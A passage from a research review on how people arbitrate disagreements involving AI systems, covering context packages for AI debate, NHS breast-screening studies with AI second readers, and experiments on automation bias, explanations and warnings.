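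There is no comparable result for people. The human studies by Rahman and by Carro each used three rounds and did not vary the number. In the COVID-19 debates, the rounds also let judges ask questions, and an answer to a judge's own question is probably more useful than a fourth speech on a point the judge already understands. More rounds will not settle every dispute. Michael and colleagues warned in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that on some questions both debaters' best arguments may be too complex for the judge, which leaves a stalemate.

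### From a debate to a context package

An arbitrator could reasonably start with one short argument from each system and one specific objection from each to the other's position, and probably doesn't need a full debate transcript. The objections matter most, because two separate arguments can both sound convincing without addressing the same point. In the skull case, each agent would have had to explain why the other had misread the bone's position, which would have exposed the contradiction that the summary hid.

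The package should not present one answer as the default. Recchia's participants saw GPT-4's answer first, and their research then mostly reinforced it. Showing the two positions in the same format, without the systems' names or past accuracy, would reduce this effect. Past accuracy is sometimes useful, though, so the arbitrator could see it after forming a first opinion. No experiment described here tests that order. The arbitrator should also be able to answer "neither", since otherwise, when both answers are wrong, they would tend to pick whichever one sounds better.

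Quotations should come from the original record, and software should check that they match it. Each one should also link to the surrounding text. In the dispute about the running shoes, the user's agent might accurately quote a shop's promise of 30-day returns when the next line on the page excludes clearance items. The quotation would pass the software's check, and the arbitrator would find the exclusion only by reading on.

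Access to the evidence is harder to get right than it seems. The forum post *limited verification can hurt debate oversight* reports debates between an honest and a dishonest model, with varying gaps between what the debaters and the model judge knew, and finds that limited verification can make oversight worse. Recchia's freelancers had far more access and still became surer of wrong answers. Partial evidence can mislead when it confirms the parts of an argument that nobody disputes, as when a wrong legal conclusion cites a real rule. The package should therefore show the arbitrator exactly where the two systems differ and include what is needed to test that point, such as the disputed input or the full document.

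Even then, the arbitrator must know enough to understand the result of the test. The people in these studies were mostly laypeople judging unfamiliar subjects, and 20 minutes of research could not give them the expertise of a surgeon or lawyer. A specialist who can examine the original evidence may depend much less on how well each side argues.

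## Breast screening: specialists arbitrating between a human reader and AI

In breast screening, specialists arbitrate disagreements between a colleague and an AI program that draws boxes on X-ray images, and researchers can later find out which women had cancer. Screening is therefore good evidence of how experts treat an AI's side of a disagreement, but weaker evidence of how they would choose between two AI systems.

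### How the NHS settles disagreements

The NHS Breast Screening Programme invites women aged 50 to 70 for a mammogram every three years. Two readers, who may be radiologists or specially trained radiographers, examine each woman's images and decide whether to recall her for further tests. England's official guidance for readers, *Breast screening* (2024), requires double reading but lets each service decide which cases go to arbitration. Some services arbitrate only when the readers disagree, while others also arbitrate when both want to recall the woman, for example to bring down a high recall rate. The arbitrator can be a third reader or a small panel.

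Anyone who arbitrates alone or leads a panel should read at least 5,000 cases a year, help make decisions in the clinics that examine recalled women, and regularly review cancers that screening missed. They therefore learn the outcomes of many of their decisions, which few of the arbitrators in earlier sections could do.

Arbitration mainly prevents unnecessary recalls. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, describes a study of 805,206 women at 33 British centres. The first reader wanted to recall 4.76% of them, and at least one of the two readers wanted to recall 6.19%. Arbitration reduced the share recalled to 4.08%. According to the NHS guidance, an arbitrator cannot increase the share of cancers that screening detects (its sensitivity) but can increase the share of healthy women it does not recall (its specificity).

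Nobody has established the best way to arbitrate, even between two human readers. Hackney, Szczepura and colleagues, in *Review of the Evidence on the Use of Arbitration or Consensus*, found 26 relevant papers and a lack of guidance and evidence on how to resolve conflicting readings.

### An AI as the second reader

*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an AI replaces one of the two readers. Google supplied the AI and employs some of the researchers. They selected 50,000 women screened at two London centres, most of them in 2016. They excluded 4,354 women whose images the AI could not process, for example because of breast implants, and another 44 with inadequate records, which left 45,602.

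The researchers tested two versions of the process on every woman's case. The human arm used the decisions of the two original readers. The AI arm kept the first reader's decision and replaced the second reader's with the AI's. Twenty-two NHS readers then arbitrated the cases that each centre's rules would have sent to arbitration. Centre 1 arbitrated only disagreements, while centre 2 arbitrated whenever either reader wanted a recall. There were 8,732 arbitrations, 3,449 in the human arm and 5,283 in the AI arm. The mammograms were years old, so none of the arbitrations affected a patient.

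The arbitrators had between 3 and 36 years of experience, but only one had used AI before. Their training included a ten-minute video and 100 practice cases that showed the AI's decision alongside the correct answer.

The arbitrators worked in pairs. They first looked at the current mammograms and any from the previous screening round. Then they saw the human reader's opinion together with copies of the images on which the AI had drawn boxes around suspicious areas. They had to view everything before deciding. Looking at the mammograms before seeing either opinion is a sensible precaution, although the arbitrators already knew that the human reader or the AI had probably flagged the case.

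The arbitrators did not see the score the AI calculates for each box, so a box that had barely passed the AI's threshold looked the same as one with a very high score. The AI also gave no reason for its recalls. A human reader who recommends a recall must enter a reason in the NHS computer system. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a companion to Warren's study, note that the AI cannot yet fill in this field. The context package therefore presented the human's case more fully than the AI's, although for about a quarter of the women at centre 1 and 7.5% at centre 2, the paperwork did not show where the human reader had seen a problem.

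### What happened to the AI's recalls

After arbitration, the two arms performed almost equally well.

| After arbitration | Two human readers | Human reader and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Specificity | 96.5% | 96.8% |
| Women recalled | 4.2% | 3.9% |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 7.6 | 7.8 |

The AI arm easily met the study's main criterion, that its sensitivity and specificity be no more than five percentage points worse. The differences in recalls and detection were not statistically significant. Sensitivity looks low because the researchers counted every cancer diagnosed within 39 months of the mammogram. These included interval cancers, which cause symptoms between screening rounds, and next-round cancers, which readers found at the following screening. The original screening had missed both kinds, so including them let the researchers check whether the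 AI would have led to an earlier diagnosis.

Before arbitration, it looked as though it would. The table shows the share of cancers that at least one of the two readers flagged, and the share still flagged after arbitration.

| Type of cancer | Number | Two human readers | Human reader and AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found at the original screening | 352 | 100% → 92.6% | 99.1% → 92.3% |
| Interval | 136 | 15.4% → 5.9% | 32.4% → 8.8% |
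| Next-round | 235 | 12.8% → 5.5% | 34.0% → 8.1% |

Converted to counts, these percentages mean that the human reader and the AI together flagged 473 of the 723 cancers before arbitration, while the two human readers flagged 403. After arbitration the totals were 356 and 347, so the AI arm's lead fell from 70 cancers to nine.

Kelly's companion study shows why it matters to test the arbitrators as well as the AI. Using old records from five screening services, Kelly and colleagues calculated that replacing the second reader with the AI would increase cancer detection by 17.7% to 20.2%, depending on a service's arbitration rules. With real arbitrators in Warren's study, detection rose only from 7.6 to 7.8 per 1,000.

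In 93 cases, the arbitrators overruled the AI's correct recommendation to recall a woman with cancer, which is under-reliance. Thirteen of these cancers were found at the original screening, 28 were interval cancers and 52 were next-round cancers. The AI had marked something suspicious in about 105 (28.3%) of the women with interval or next-round cancers, and the arbitrators overruled it in 80 of these cases (76%).

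The specialists also overruled 2,307 of the 3,124 recalls (74%) the AI had recommended for healthy women. They rejected the AI's early warnings about as often as its false alarms, so they apparently could not tell the two apart with the information they had. They did much better with the cancers found at the original screening, overruling the AI in only 13 of about 330 cases, although the first human reader had also flagged many of those cancers.

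### Fourteen healthy women for every cancer

Of the 8,732 arbitrations, 8,148 concerned women without cancer, or about 14 for every woman with cancer. An arbitrator who never recalled anyone would have been right 93% of the time but would have missed every cancer. This is an extreme case of the problem described in the background section, that overall accuracy can obscure the most important errors.

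It also makes the arbitrators' scepticism easier to understand. If they had accepted all of the AI's recalls, they would have recalled another 93 women with cancer and another 2,307 without it, or about 25 healthy women for each additional cancer. Among the women who were recalled in the AI arm, the ratio was four to one. Whether the additional recalls would be worthwhile depends on how one weighs earlier diagnosis against unnecessary tests and worry, a judgement the arbitrators had to make implicitly in every case.

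The specialists let 817 of the AI's false recalls stand, so they did not simply dismiss it. In some of these cases, the human reader had also wanted a recall.

Arbitration worked as a way of preventing unnecessary recalls, which is mainly how the NHS guidance describes the arbitrator's contribution. In the AI arm, it spared about 3,900 healthy women a recall but dismissed 117 cancers that one or both readers had flagged. An arbitrator whose job is to prevent unnecessary recalls will naturally be hard to persuade with a faint sign that only the AI has noticed.

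### Why arbitrators overruled correct recalls

Warren and colleagues suggest several reasons why the arbitrators overruled the AI in the 93 cases. One is that the AI had marked the wrong place. Other experts had recorded where the cancer was, or later appeared, for 84 of the 93 women.

| Where the AI drew its boxes | Women |
|---|---|
| Only on the cancer | 24 |
| On the cancer and elsewhere | 20 |
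| On one of the woman's cancers but not another | 4 |
| Not on the cancer | 36 |

In 36 cases, the AI correctly flagged the woman for recall but marked the wrong area. An arbitrator who saw nothing suspicious in that area had judged the AI's evidence correctly. A recall might still have led to the cancer being found, but counting these cases as under-reliance makes the arbitrators' judgment look worse than it was.

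Another possible reason is that superfluous boxes distracted the arbitrators. The overruled cases had an average of 1.27 wrong boxes each, compared with 0.52 across all women with cancer. However, the higher figure includes the 36 women for whom every box was wrong, so it partly measures the same problem as the table. In 24 cases, the arbitrators overruled the AI even though it had marked the cancer and nothing else. Misplaced and superfluous boxes therefore explain at most 60 of the 84 cases.

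Mammograms from the previous round could explain some of the rest, because the arbitrators could compare them with the current images, while the AI analysed only the current ones. If a mark had not changed in three years, an arbitrator might reasonably have considered it harmless. Earlier images were available for 75.3% of the overruled cancers, compared with 50.5% of all arbitrations in the AI arm. This difference is limited evidence, because most of the women in the larger group were healthy. It would be fairer to compare the overruled cancers with the cancers that the arbitrators did recall.

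The arbitrators also recorded whether the earlier images had changed their decision. For the overruled cancers with earlier images, the paper's results section reports that this happened in 65.7% of cases, while its discussion gives 71% without explaining the discrepancy. The first figure is safer because it corresponds to 46 of 70 women and the paper gives a comparable figure, 60.0%, for all cases with earlier images in the AI arm. Earlier images probably influenced many of the decisions on the overruled cancers, but the difference between 65.7% and 60.0% is small, so there is little sign that they did so much more often than in other cases.

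Distrust of the AI may also have contributed. The arbitrators were dissatisfied with its assessment in 87% of the 93 cases, compared with 48% of AI-arm arbitrations overall, though this may mean only that they disagreed with it. In a survey after the study, 15 of 21 arbitrators said they "somewhat trusted" the AI, the second-lowest of five options. Twelve thought it flagged too many calcifications, which are small and often harmless deposits of calcium, and twelve considered it unreliable when earlier images existed.

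Warren and colleagues propose showing arbitrators a confidence value and the type of abnormality for each box, letting the AI analyse earlier images, and telling arbitrators how past cases turned out. The study tested none of these. A confidence value would help only if the AI scored early cancers higher than false alarms. If both tended to score just above the threshold, it would not help arbitrators tell them apart. Feedback seems more promising, because arbitrators could learn which kinds of box tend to mark cancers.

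In a post on Google's research blog, *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, Xi and Golden (2026) call for work on building experts' trust in the AI and making its results easier to explain. More trust alone would not solve the problem, because arbitrators would also accept more of the AI's false recalls.

### Flags from colleagues and flags from AI

Arbitrators might overrule an AI because they distrust it or because it flags signs that are harder to see. The Swedish trial ScreenTrustCAD offers some evidence. Two radiologists and an AI made by Lunit each assessed the mammograms of nearly 55,000 women, and radiologists then discussed every case that any of the three had flagged. The figures come from *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie.

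| Who flagged the mammogram | Share of women recalled | Share of recalled women who had cancer |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| AI | 4.6% | 22% |
| Both radiologists | 57.2% | 2.5% |
| One radiologist and AI | 38.6% | 25% |
| Both radiologists and AI | 82.6% | 34.2% |

For every 1,000 women flagged by one radiologist alone, the discussion would lead to 142 recalls and about five cancer diagnoses, compared with 46 recalls and about ten diagnoses for every 1,000 flagged only by the AI. The radiologists were about three times as likely to recall a woman when a colleague had flagged her, although women flagged by a colleague were about half as likely to be diagnosed with cancer.

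This looks like a bias against the AI, and the researchers write that "differential reliance" may reduce the benefits of using it. But they caution that the signs the AI flagged may have been less obvious to a radiologist. The table also doesn't show how many of the women who were not recalled had cancer. If the radiologists recalled the few women whose AI-flagged signs looked dangerous, few of the others may have had cancer. Only longer follow-up can show whether the radiologists should have recalled more of them.

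Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, tried to separate the source of a flag from its content. In their experiment in France, either an AI or one of five radiologists read the mammograms of 220 women first. Four other radiologists then reviewed this single opinion and made the final decision. The first reader's marks appeared in the same kind of box whether they came from the AI or a radiologist, but in half of the cases the reviewers knew which it was.

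These reviewers were more critical of the AI than of human readers. When the researchers compared first readings that were equally right or wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the first reader was an AI, mainly because the reviewers rejected its false alarms more often. Knowing who had read the images first raised the share of readings in which they corrected an error, from 13.6% to 19.1%. According to the paper's abstract, this rise came from knowing that the first reader was an AI, but according to its results section, it came from knowing the first reader's identity, whether AI or human.

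The extra scrutiny did not make up for the AI's errors. Final decisions were correct in 80.8% of readings when the AI read first, compared with 85.0% when a radiologist did. Accuracy was lower with the AI because it raised more false alarms at the threshold the researchers had chosen.

The reviewers also dismissed 13 correct flags, all from the AI. They knew the flag came from the AI in seven of these cases and did not know in six. If distrust of the AI had been the main cause, most of the dismissals would probably have occurred when they knew. A better explanation is the type of cancer, since most were small masses or subtle asymmetries. The reviewers had no earlier mammograms, so these cannot have influenced their decisions. But 13 cases are too few to rule out distrust, and a reviewer might sometimes have guessed the source from the kind of mark it flagged.

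Nearly four in ten of the women in this experiment had cancer, which may have made the reviewers more alert than they would be in a clinic. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* shows how large this effect can be. Radiologists in ordinary screening had flagged 34% of 758 examinations, but radiologists without AI flagged 59% of the same examinations in a study where half of the cases were cancers. The mix of cases in Warren's study was much closer to real screening, so its rate of under-reliance is probably more realistic.

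### Quick decisions in Aberdeen

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes the GEMINI study, which used an AI in a working clinic and followed 10,889 women who attended screening in the Aberdeen region in 2023. Two people read each mammogram and a third settled any disagreement, all without seeing the AI's opinion. If they decided not to recall a woman but the AI recommended recalling her, two or three senior readers reviewed the case with the areas the AI had flagged as suspicious outlined.

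This happened 1,345 times. The senior readers recalled 55 women, and 11 of them had cancer. Routine screening had found 106 cancers, so the extra step increased detection by about 10%. Four of the 11 had already been through arbitration between human readers without being recalled.

Most of these reviews were very short.

| Time spent on the review | Cases | Women recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
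| Up to 30 seconds | 848 | 7 | 3 |
| 30 to 60 seconds | 357 | 19 | 4 |
| 1 to 2 minutes | 114 | 19 | 2 |
| 2 to 5 minutes | 16 | 5 | 2 |
| Not recorded | 10 | 5 | 0 |

The senior readers may have checked flags properly, rather than dismissing them automatically, even when they rejected them in under 30 seconds. An ordinary reading takes only about a minute, and they had to check no more than three outlined areas in each view. They also gave specific reasons for their dismissals, citing no notable change from earlier mammograms in 53.6% of the cases and a benign-looking outlined area in 30.2%. They found three of the cancers in the shortest reviews. Suspicious images take longer to assess, so the higher recall rate after longer reviews does not prove that more time leads to better decisions.

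de Vries and colleagues conclude that the readers were able to assess the AI's opinion critically and override it quickly. The speed is clear, but the quality of the decisions is not yet known. The researchers do not have three years of follow-up, so they can't tell how many of the 1,290 women who were not recalled had an early cancer. Warren's arbitrators also had experience and earlier images, and they still rejected most of the AI's correct early warnings.

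The Aberdeen readers may have been more open to faint signs because the researchers told them to recall women with subtle changes that might point to cancer, as well as those with clearly suspicious findings. The AI was also an additional check and did not replace anyone, so the clinic kept every recall its human readers had made. These differences could help explain why the AI increased detection in Aberdeen but did not significantly change it in Warren's study. The two studies also used different AI systems, so it is impossible to say how much the instructions mattered.

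According to a simulation by de Vries and colleagues, with a stricter threshold the AI would have sent 896 cases to the senior readers instead of 1,345 and still found 10 of the 11 cancers.

### Work moves from reading to arbitration

Hospitals are interested in AI readers partly because Britain has about 30% fewer radiologists than it needs. In Warren's study, the AI halved the first and second readings done by people, but it disagreed with human readers often enough that many more cases needed arbitration.

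| | Centre 1 (arbitrates disagreements) | Centre 2 (arbitrates all recalls) |
|---|---|---|
| First and second readings by people | 46,038 → 23,019 | 45,166 → 22,583 |
| Arbitrations | 891 → 2,158 | 2,558 → 3,125 |
| Share of women who went to arbitration | 3.9% → 9.4% | 11.3% → 13.8% |
| Increase in arbitrations | 142% | 22% |

The increase was much larger at centre 1 because its two human readers had rarely disagreed. Centre 2 was already arbitrating every recall, so the AI added relatively few cases. A service that arbitrates only disagreements should therefore expect a larger increase.

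Warren and colleagues assumed that an arbitration takes as much staff time as five single readings. On that basis, the extra arbitrations offset 28% of the readings saved at centre 1 (6,335 of 23,019) and 13% at centre 2.

The paper reports a saving in reading time of 36% at centre 1 and 44% at centre 2. These percentages match the net saving divided by the time spent on first and second readings alone. If the total also includes the time staff already spent on arbitration, the savings are 33% and 34%. They would be slightly smaller still if the calculation included women whose images the AI could not process, since two people would still have to read those images. Kelly and colleagues included both existing arbitration time and unprocessable images, and calculated a saving of 32% across five services, even though the number of arbitrations rose by 60%. An earlier simulation by Sharma and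 Ng, using a different AI, gave a saving of 30% to 45%, while the share of cases sent to arbitration rose from 3.3% to 12.3%.

Even a saving of a third would be valuable, but it would not benefit all staff equally. Radiographers can do many of the first and second readings, but in some services only doctors arbitrate. The NHS guidance requires anyone who arbitrates alone to be at consultant level. In a centre with enough readers but too few arbitrators, the AI could save the readers time while giving the arbitrators more work.

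The AI's threshold strongly affects how much work it adds. When Kelly and colleagues ran Google's AI in the background at 12 London screening sites in 2023, they set its threshold using mammograms from 2016. The newer images differed from the old ones, and the AI recommended recalling 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the human first readers recommended 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks, the researchers made the threshold stricter, which lowered the AI's rates to 6.7% and 10%. The AI's results did not affect care, so no arbitrator had to review the extra recalls. In a live system, arbitrators would have faced a sudden increase in disputes, most of them false alarms.

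The much larger EDITH trial, which England launched on 23 November, will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). It will examine whether AI can replace one of the two readers. The New Statesman's *UK trial tests AI to improve breast cancer detection* (2026) reports that Cambridge is the first of 30 planned sites. The Royal College of Radiologists welcomes the trial in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* but warns that it will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists. The rise in arbitrations supports that warning, because the readers who settle these disputes are among a screening service's most experienced staff.

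## Experiments on why reviewers approve wrong recommendations

The arbitrators in breast screening often rejected the AI's correct warnings. In most of the experiments below, people made the opposite mistake and approved wrong recommendations. Nearly all of these people were reviewers, not arbitrators. But because the researchers usually changed one thing at a time, such as the name on the recommendation or the effort needed to reject it, the experiments are better evidence about causes than clinic records are.

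### The same wrong mark from a colleague or an AI

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to check a mark supposedly given to a student's exercise. Each teacher saw one exercise in their own subject, with a list showing which of the five answers were correct. The suggested mark was always 5 out of 10, which was too harsh for exercises with four correct answers, which deserved 8, and too generous for those with one, which deserved 2. The researchers told about half of the teachers that a colleague had given the mark and the rest that an AI had.

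Each teacher then gave their own mark. The table shows how far, on average, these marks were from the deserved mark. A teacher who kept the 5 was three points off.

| Suggested mark of 5 | Labelled as a colleague's | Labelled as an AI's |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (the work deserved 8) | 1.38 points off | 1.58 points off |
| Too lenient (the work deserved 2) | 1.93 points off | 1.81 points off |

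Goulas and colleagues report that when the mark was too harsh, the AI label increased the remaining error by 0.30 points, or 22%. This estimate comes from a statistical model that adjusts for characteristics such as age, subject and experience. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.20 points, or 14%. For lenient marks, the label made no significant difference.

The label matters less than the headline figure suggests, because most of the error under the AI label would probably have remained without it. Even when the mark came from a colleague, teachers ended up an average of 1.38 points away from the correct mark, which they could have worked out by counting the correct answers. The averages don't show how many teachers rubber-stamped the 5. If half of them kept it and the other half corrected it fully, the average error would be 1.5 points, the same as if every teacher had moved halfway to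 the correct mark.

Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers took the AI's harshness as a sign of competence. The evidence for this is weak because teachers rated the grader's ability only after choosing their own mark, so they may have adjusted the rating to fit that choice. The paper also reports that teachers considered the AI less able than a colleague in both scenarios, yet it explains the harsh result by saying that the AI label raised the grader's perceived ability.

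The effect of the AI label on harsh marks was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. Some of these differences are uncertain, but they give no reason to assume that people who know the technology best will supervise it best. The teachers were, on average, slightly unwilling to let AI grade students' work, but this general scepticism did not protect them. Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that "distrust didn't make them more vigilant".

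Hiding the source of a recommendation does not always help reviewers catch errors. In the French mammography experiment by Sossavi and colleagues, reviewers corrected more errors when they knew who had read the images first. Knowing the source can make people more or less critical, depending on what they believe about that source, so an organisation would have to test the effect on its own staff.

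### The extra work of saying no

Rejecting a recommendation often takes more effort than approving it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) tested whether this extra effort affects reviewers' decisions. They asked 2,784 people in the United States to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' greenhouse gas reports. Each participant saw ten tables, each with a suggested value, and marked each value as correct or incorrect. Half also had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a suggestion. The researchers had written the suggestions, so they knew which ones were wrong.

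Participants who had to supply a correction rejected fewer of the AI's values than those who did not. They missed more of its errors but raised fewer false alarms. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference was not significant after adjusting for participants' characteristics. Having to look for the right value may have led some participants to see that the AI had already found it.

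Judged by accuracy alone, the extra step did no harm. Four of the seven suggestions that counted towards these results were wrong. Most working systems are right much more often, so with them a drop in false alarms would raise accuracy further and make the additional missed errors even harder to notice.

The problem is that reviewers had to do extra work when they rejected a value, because they had to correct it, but not when they approved one. A designer could let reviewers reject a value with one click and send it to someone else for correction, or could make approval more work too by requiring reviewers to point to the cell the value came from. Beck and colleagues tested neither design. An arbitrator faces a similar imbalance, because choosing one system's answer takes a click, while rejecting both may require working out a third.

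The researchers also made the AI's first three suggestions either all correct or all wrong, but this made no difference to how people treated the remaining seven. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of participants also made no difference, perhaps because it was small and few people could expect to win it.

The types of error suggest that the bonus also failed because participants lacked the knowledge to judge some of the suggestions, which greater motivation could not fix. Participants caught 82% of the suggestions with mistyped or invented figures and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. In one table, the AI's value was correct, but recognising this took specialist knowledge, and only 21% of participants accepted it.

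Few of these people seem to have been rubber-stamping. They spent an average of 48 seconds on each of the last seven tables, and about as long on wrong suggestions as on right ones. Reviewers who approve errors despite checking carefully need better information more than they need encouragement to pay attention.

About 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey on their attitudes to AI a week earlier. Those with more favourable attitudes missed more errors and were less accurate. This fits the finding that technologically confident teachers deferred more to a harsh AI mark. But the sceptics also rejected more correct values. They may have differed in other ways too, because the researchers could not assign attitudes at random.

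### Written reasons and wrong rejections

Many designers respond to the risk of blind approval by having the AI explain itself. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, using real applications to MIT Solve, which funds projects with a social purpose. They asked 228 evaluators, 72 of them experts, to screen 48 entries to a health equity competition. Each evaluator worked under two of three conditions: alone, with a recommendation from GPT-4 to pass or reject the entry, or with that recommendation and written reasons for it.

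Evaluators were 9 percentage points more likely to reject an entry when they had GPT-4's advice, with or without written reasons. Seeing the reasons did not change how often they followed a recommendation to reject on factual grounds. When GPT-4 recommended rejection on a matter of judgment, evaluators followed it 12 points more often if they saw its reasons. Experts and non-experts reacted in much the same way.

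Evaluators who agree with the AI more often may simply be right more often, so Lane and colleagues compared the evaluators' decisions with those of independent experts. In a later version of the work, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), Lane, Boussioux and colleagues report that evaluators given AI advice, with or without written reasons, made better decisions than those given none, but the written reasons brought no further improvement.

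The reasons did increase agreement with the AI when it was wrong, at least when it recommended rejection. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes the 2026 version of the paper, in which the reasons substantially increased the number of entries that evaluators rejected but the experts would have passed. Only recommendations without reasons improved decisions. The researchers think that people read the persuasive text instead of checking the entry.

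*AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, the consultancy Okoone's summary of the 2026 version, reports that evaluators who had not seen the AI's recommendations agreed with them 54% of the time. Evaluators who saw the recommendations agreed about 75% of the time, whether or not the AI gave reasons. The reasons mainly changed which recommendations people accepted, so the overall rate of agreement would not have revealed their effect. They also reduced the number of weak entries that got through, which an organisation worried mainly about fraud might want. But when the aim is to find unusual ideas, a wrongly rejected entry may go unnoticed.

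"Wrong" here means the AI disagreed with a panel of four experts. Their judgment is a reasonable benchmark, but nobody yet knows which projects would have succeeded. The right answers were much clearer for the teachers' marks and the emissions figures.

### When explanations help and when they mislead

*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at people who abandon a correct answer. The researchers had 200 people classify prices with help from an AI, and showed some of them which features had influenced each recommendation. They compared each person's first judgment with their final decision to count how often people switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one, and how often the AI corrected a mistake.

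The explanations had two opposing effects on harmful switches. They directly reduced them by making the AI more transparent. But they also made people trust the AI's competence more and see it as more responsible for the decision, and both of these perceptions were associated with more harmful switches. Matschak and colleagues found no comparable pattern in switches from wrong answers to right ones.

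The trust and responsibility results are only suggestive evidence of why people switched, because they come from participants' own ratings, which the researchers did not assign at random. They could still account for why explanations help in some studies and do harm in others, since an explanation can reveal an error to someone who checks it but reassure someone who doesn't.

SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes experiments by Cohen, Kraus and colleagues in which people caught 16.2% of the AI's mistakes when they saw a fluent explanation, and 37.5% when they saw only the AI's estimate of how likely it was to be right. But in an August 2026 revision of their paper, the researchers reported that the differences among the four kinds of support they tested were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055). They now conclude that "no single support strategy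 is universally effective".

An explanation is most likely to help when checking it is easier than doing the task. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes a reading experiment where people could check an AI's work by reading the passage or by studying the AI's summary and explanation. The two were equally hard, so people tended to accept the AI's answer. In the AI debate about a faulty program, the critic's message was more useful because it gave the judge a specific input to test.

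Explanations can also change how often people override an AI without making the overrides more accurate. Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which people overrode recommendations 4.5 percentage points more often when the explanation highlighted gender instead of factors relevant to the task. They suspected bias, but these overrides were no more accurate.

People may also avoid an explanation that could complicate their decision. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders, using an AI's predictions of who would default. When the explanations revealed that the AI penalised women or non-White borrowers, participants became more likely to override its most profitable recommendation. When their own bonuses depended on repayment, they still asked for the predictions but avoided the explanations. A context package should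 therefore not hide essential information behind an optional "show reasons" button.

The review by Romeo and Conti reaches a similar conclusion from 35 studies with 19,774 participants. They found that explanations often make a system more acceptable without making decisions more accurate. Explanations that are too technical or too simple can strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI. Designs that made people put effort into verifying the advice were more promising.

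Romeo and Conti included only journal articles on automation bias or over-reliance, and left out trust studies that did not address automation bias. Their review is therefore useful for comparing possible causes of over-reliance, but not for estimating how often people rely on AI too much rather than too little.

### Warnings about errors

A warning is easier to produce than an explanation and gives the reviewer less to read. Vicente and Matute (2026) tested warnings in three experiments, reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. Participants classified pictures of tissue samples as healthy or diseased based on whether they contained more dark or light cells. The disease and the AI were both fictional. The AI's errors were all false alarms for some participants and all missed cases of the disease for others.

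In the first phase, participants classified 60 samples, and most groups had the AI's help. The participants then classified another 25 without help, which showed whether they had picked up the AI's bias.

| Experiment | Groups and number of participants | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time (64); told that it was right 80% of the time (52); told neither (59) | Stating the error rate reduced the influence of the AI's mistakes more than stating its accuracy |
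| 2 | General warning about AI errors and bias (100); no warning (98) | The warning reduced the bias that participants picked up |
| 3 | AI and a warning (81); AI without a warning (84); a warning but no AI (78) | The warning gave some protection, but people with the AI still made more errors than people without it |

The two descriptions in the first experiment, "wrong 20% of the time" and "right 80% of the time", mean the same thing. The wording of a context package can therefore influence a decision even when the facts are identical. An arbitrator who reads that one system is "92% accurate" and the other has "an 8% error rate" might favour the first, even though they are equally accurate.

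The third experiment shows the limits of a warning. People could do the task well on their own, so ignoring the AI was the safest choice, but even participants who received a warning did not consistently ignore it. The result may not carry over to tasks that people find hard, where an imperfect AI can still help overall. The experiment was also short, and someone who sees the same warning above every case for a year may stop reading it.

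Megalokonomou is less optimistic about warnings. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, she argues that telling people AI can be wrong is not enough, and that they need to see how and when their own judgment is likely to fail. Her team is developing training for teachers based on this idea but has not yet reported results.

### Saying "I don't know"

Sometimes the right response to a recommendation is to say "I don't know" rather than approve or reject it. In five experiments, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, gave 3,132 people difficult questions, chosen so that the AI's advice was wrong, and always let them decline to answer. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* that access to the advice cut the share of "I don't know" responses from 44%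 to 3%, and accuracy fell from 27% to 9%.

The fall in accuracy is weak evidence about how useful AI is in general, because the advice was wrong by design. The fall in "I don't know" responses matters more for disputes, and it happened whether people had asked for the advice or were shown it automatically. The section on AI debate proposed letting arbitrators answer "neither", but this experiment suggests that they may seldom do so once a system has offered them an answer.

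Rewarding correct answers and penalising wrong ones made people seek and follow the AI's advice less, answer more accurately and decline to answer more often, though they still declined far less often than people without AI. Beck's bonus had no such effect, but it rewarded only the top tenth of participants and carried no penalty for a wrong answer. The two tasks also differed in other ways, so it is impossible to say whether the penalty caused the different results.

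### Taking over a conversation from an AI

Workers at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba had to take over work that an AI had already begun, whereas people in the experiments so far had to judge a recommendation. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports on 647 customer service workers and 680,676 conversations on Alibaba's Taobao shopping platform. In August 2024, the company randomly chose 302 of the workers to supervise an AI agent that answered standard enquiries. They still handled other enquiries themselves, while the remaining 345 handled everything without the agent.

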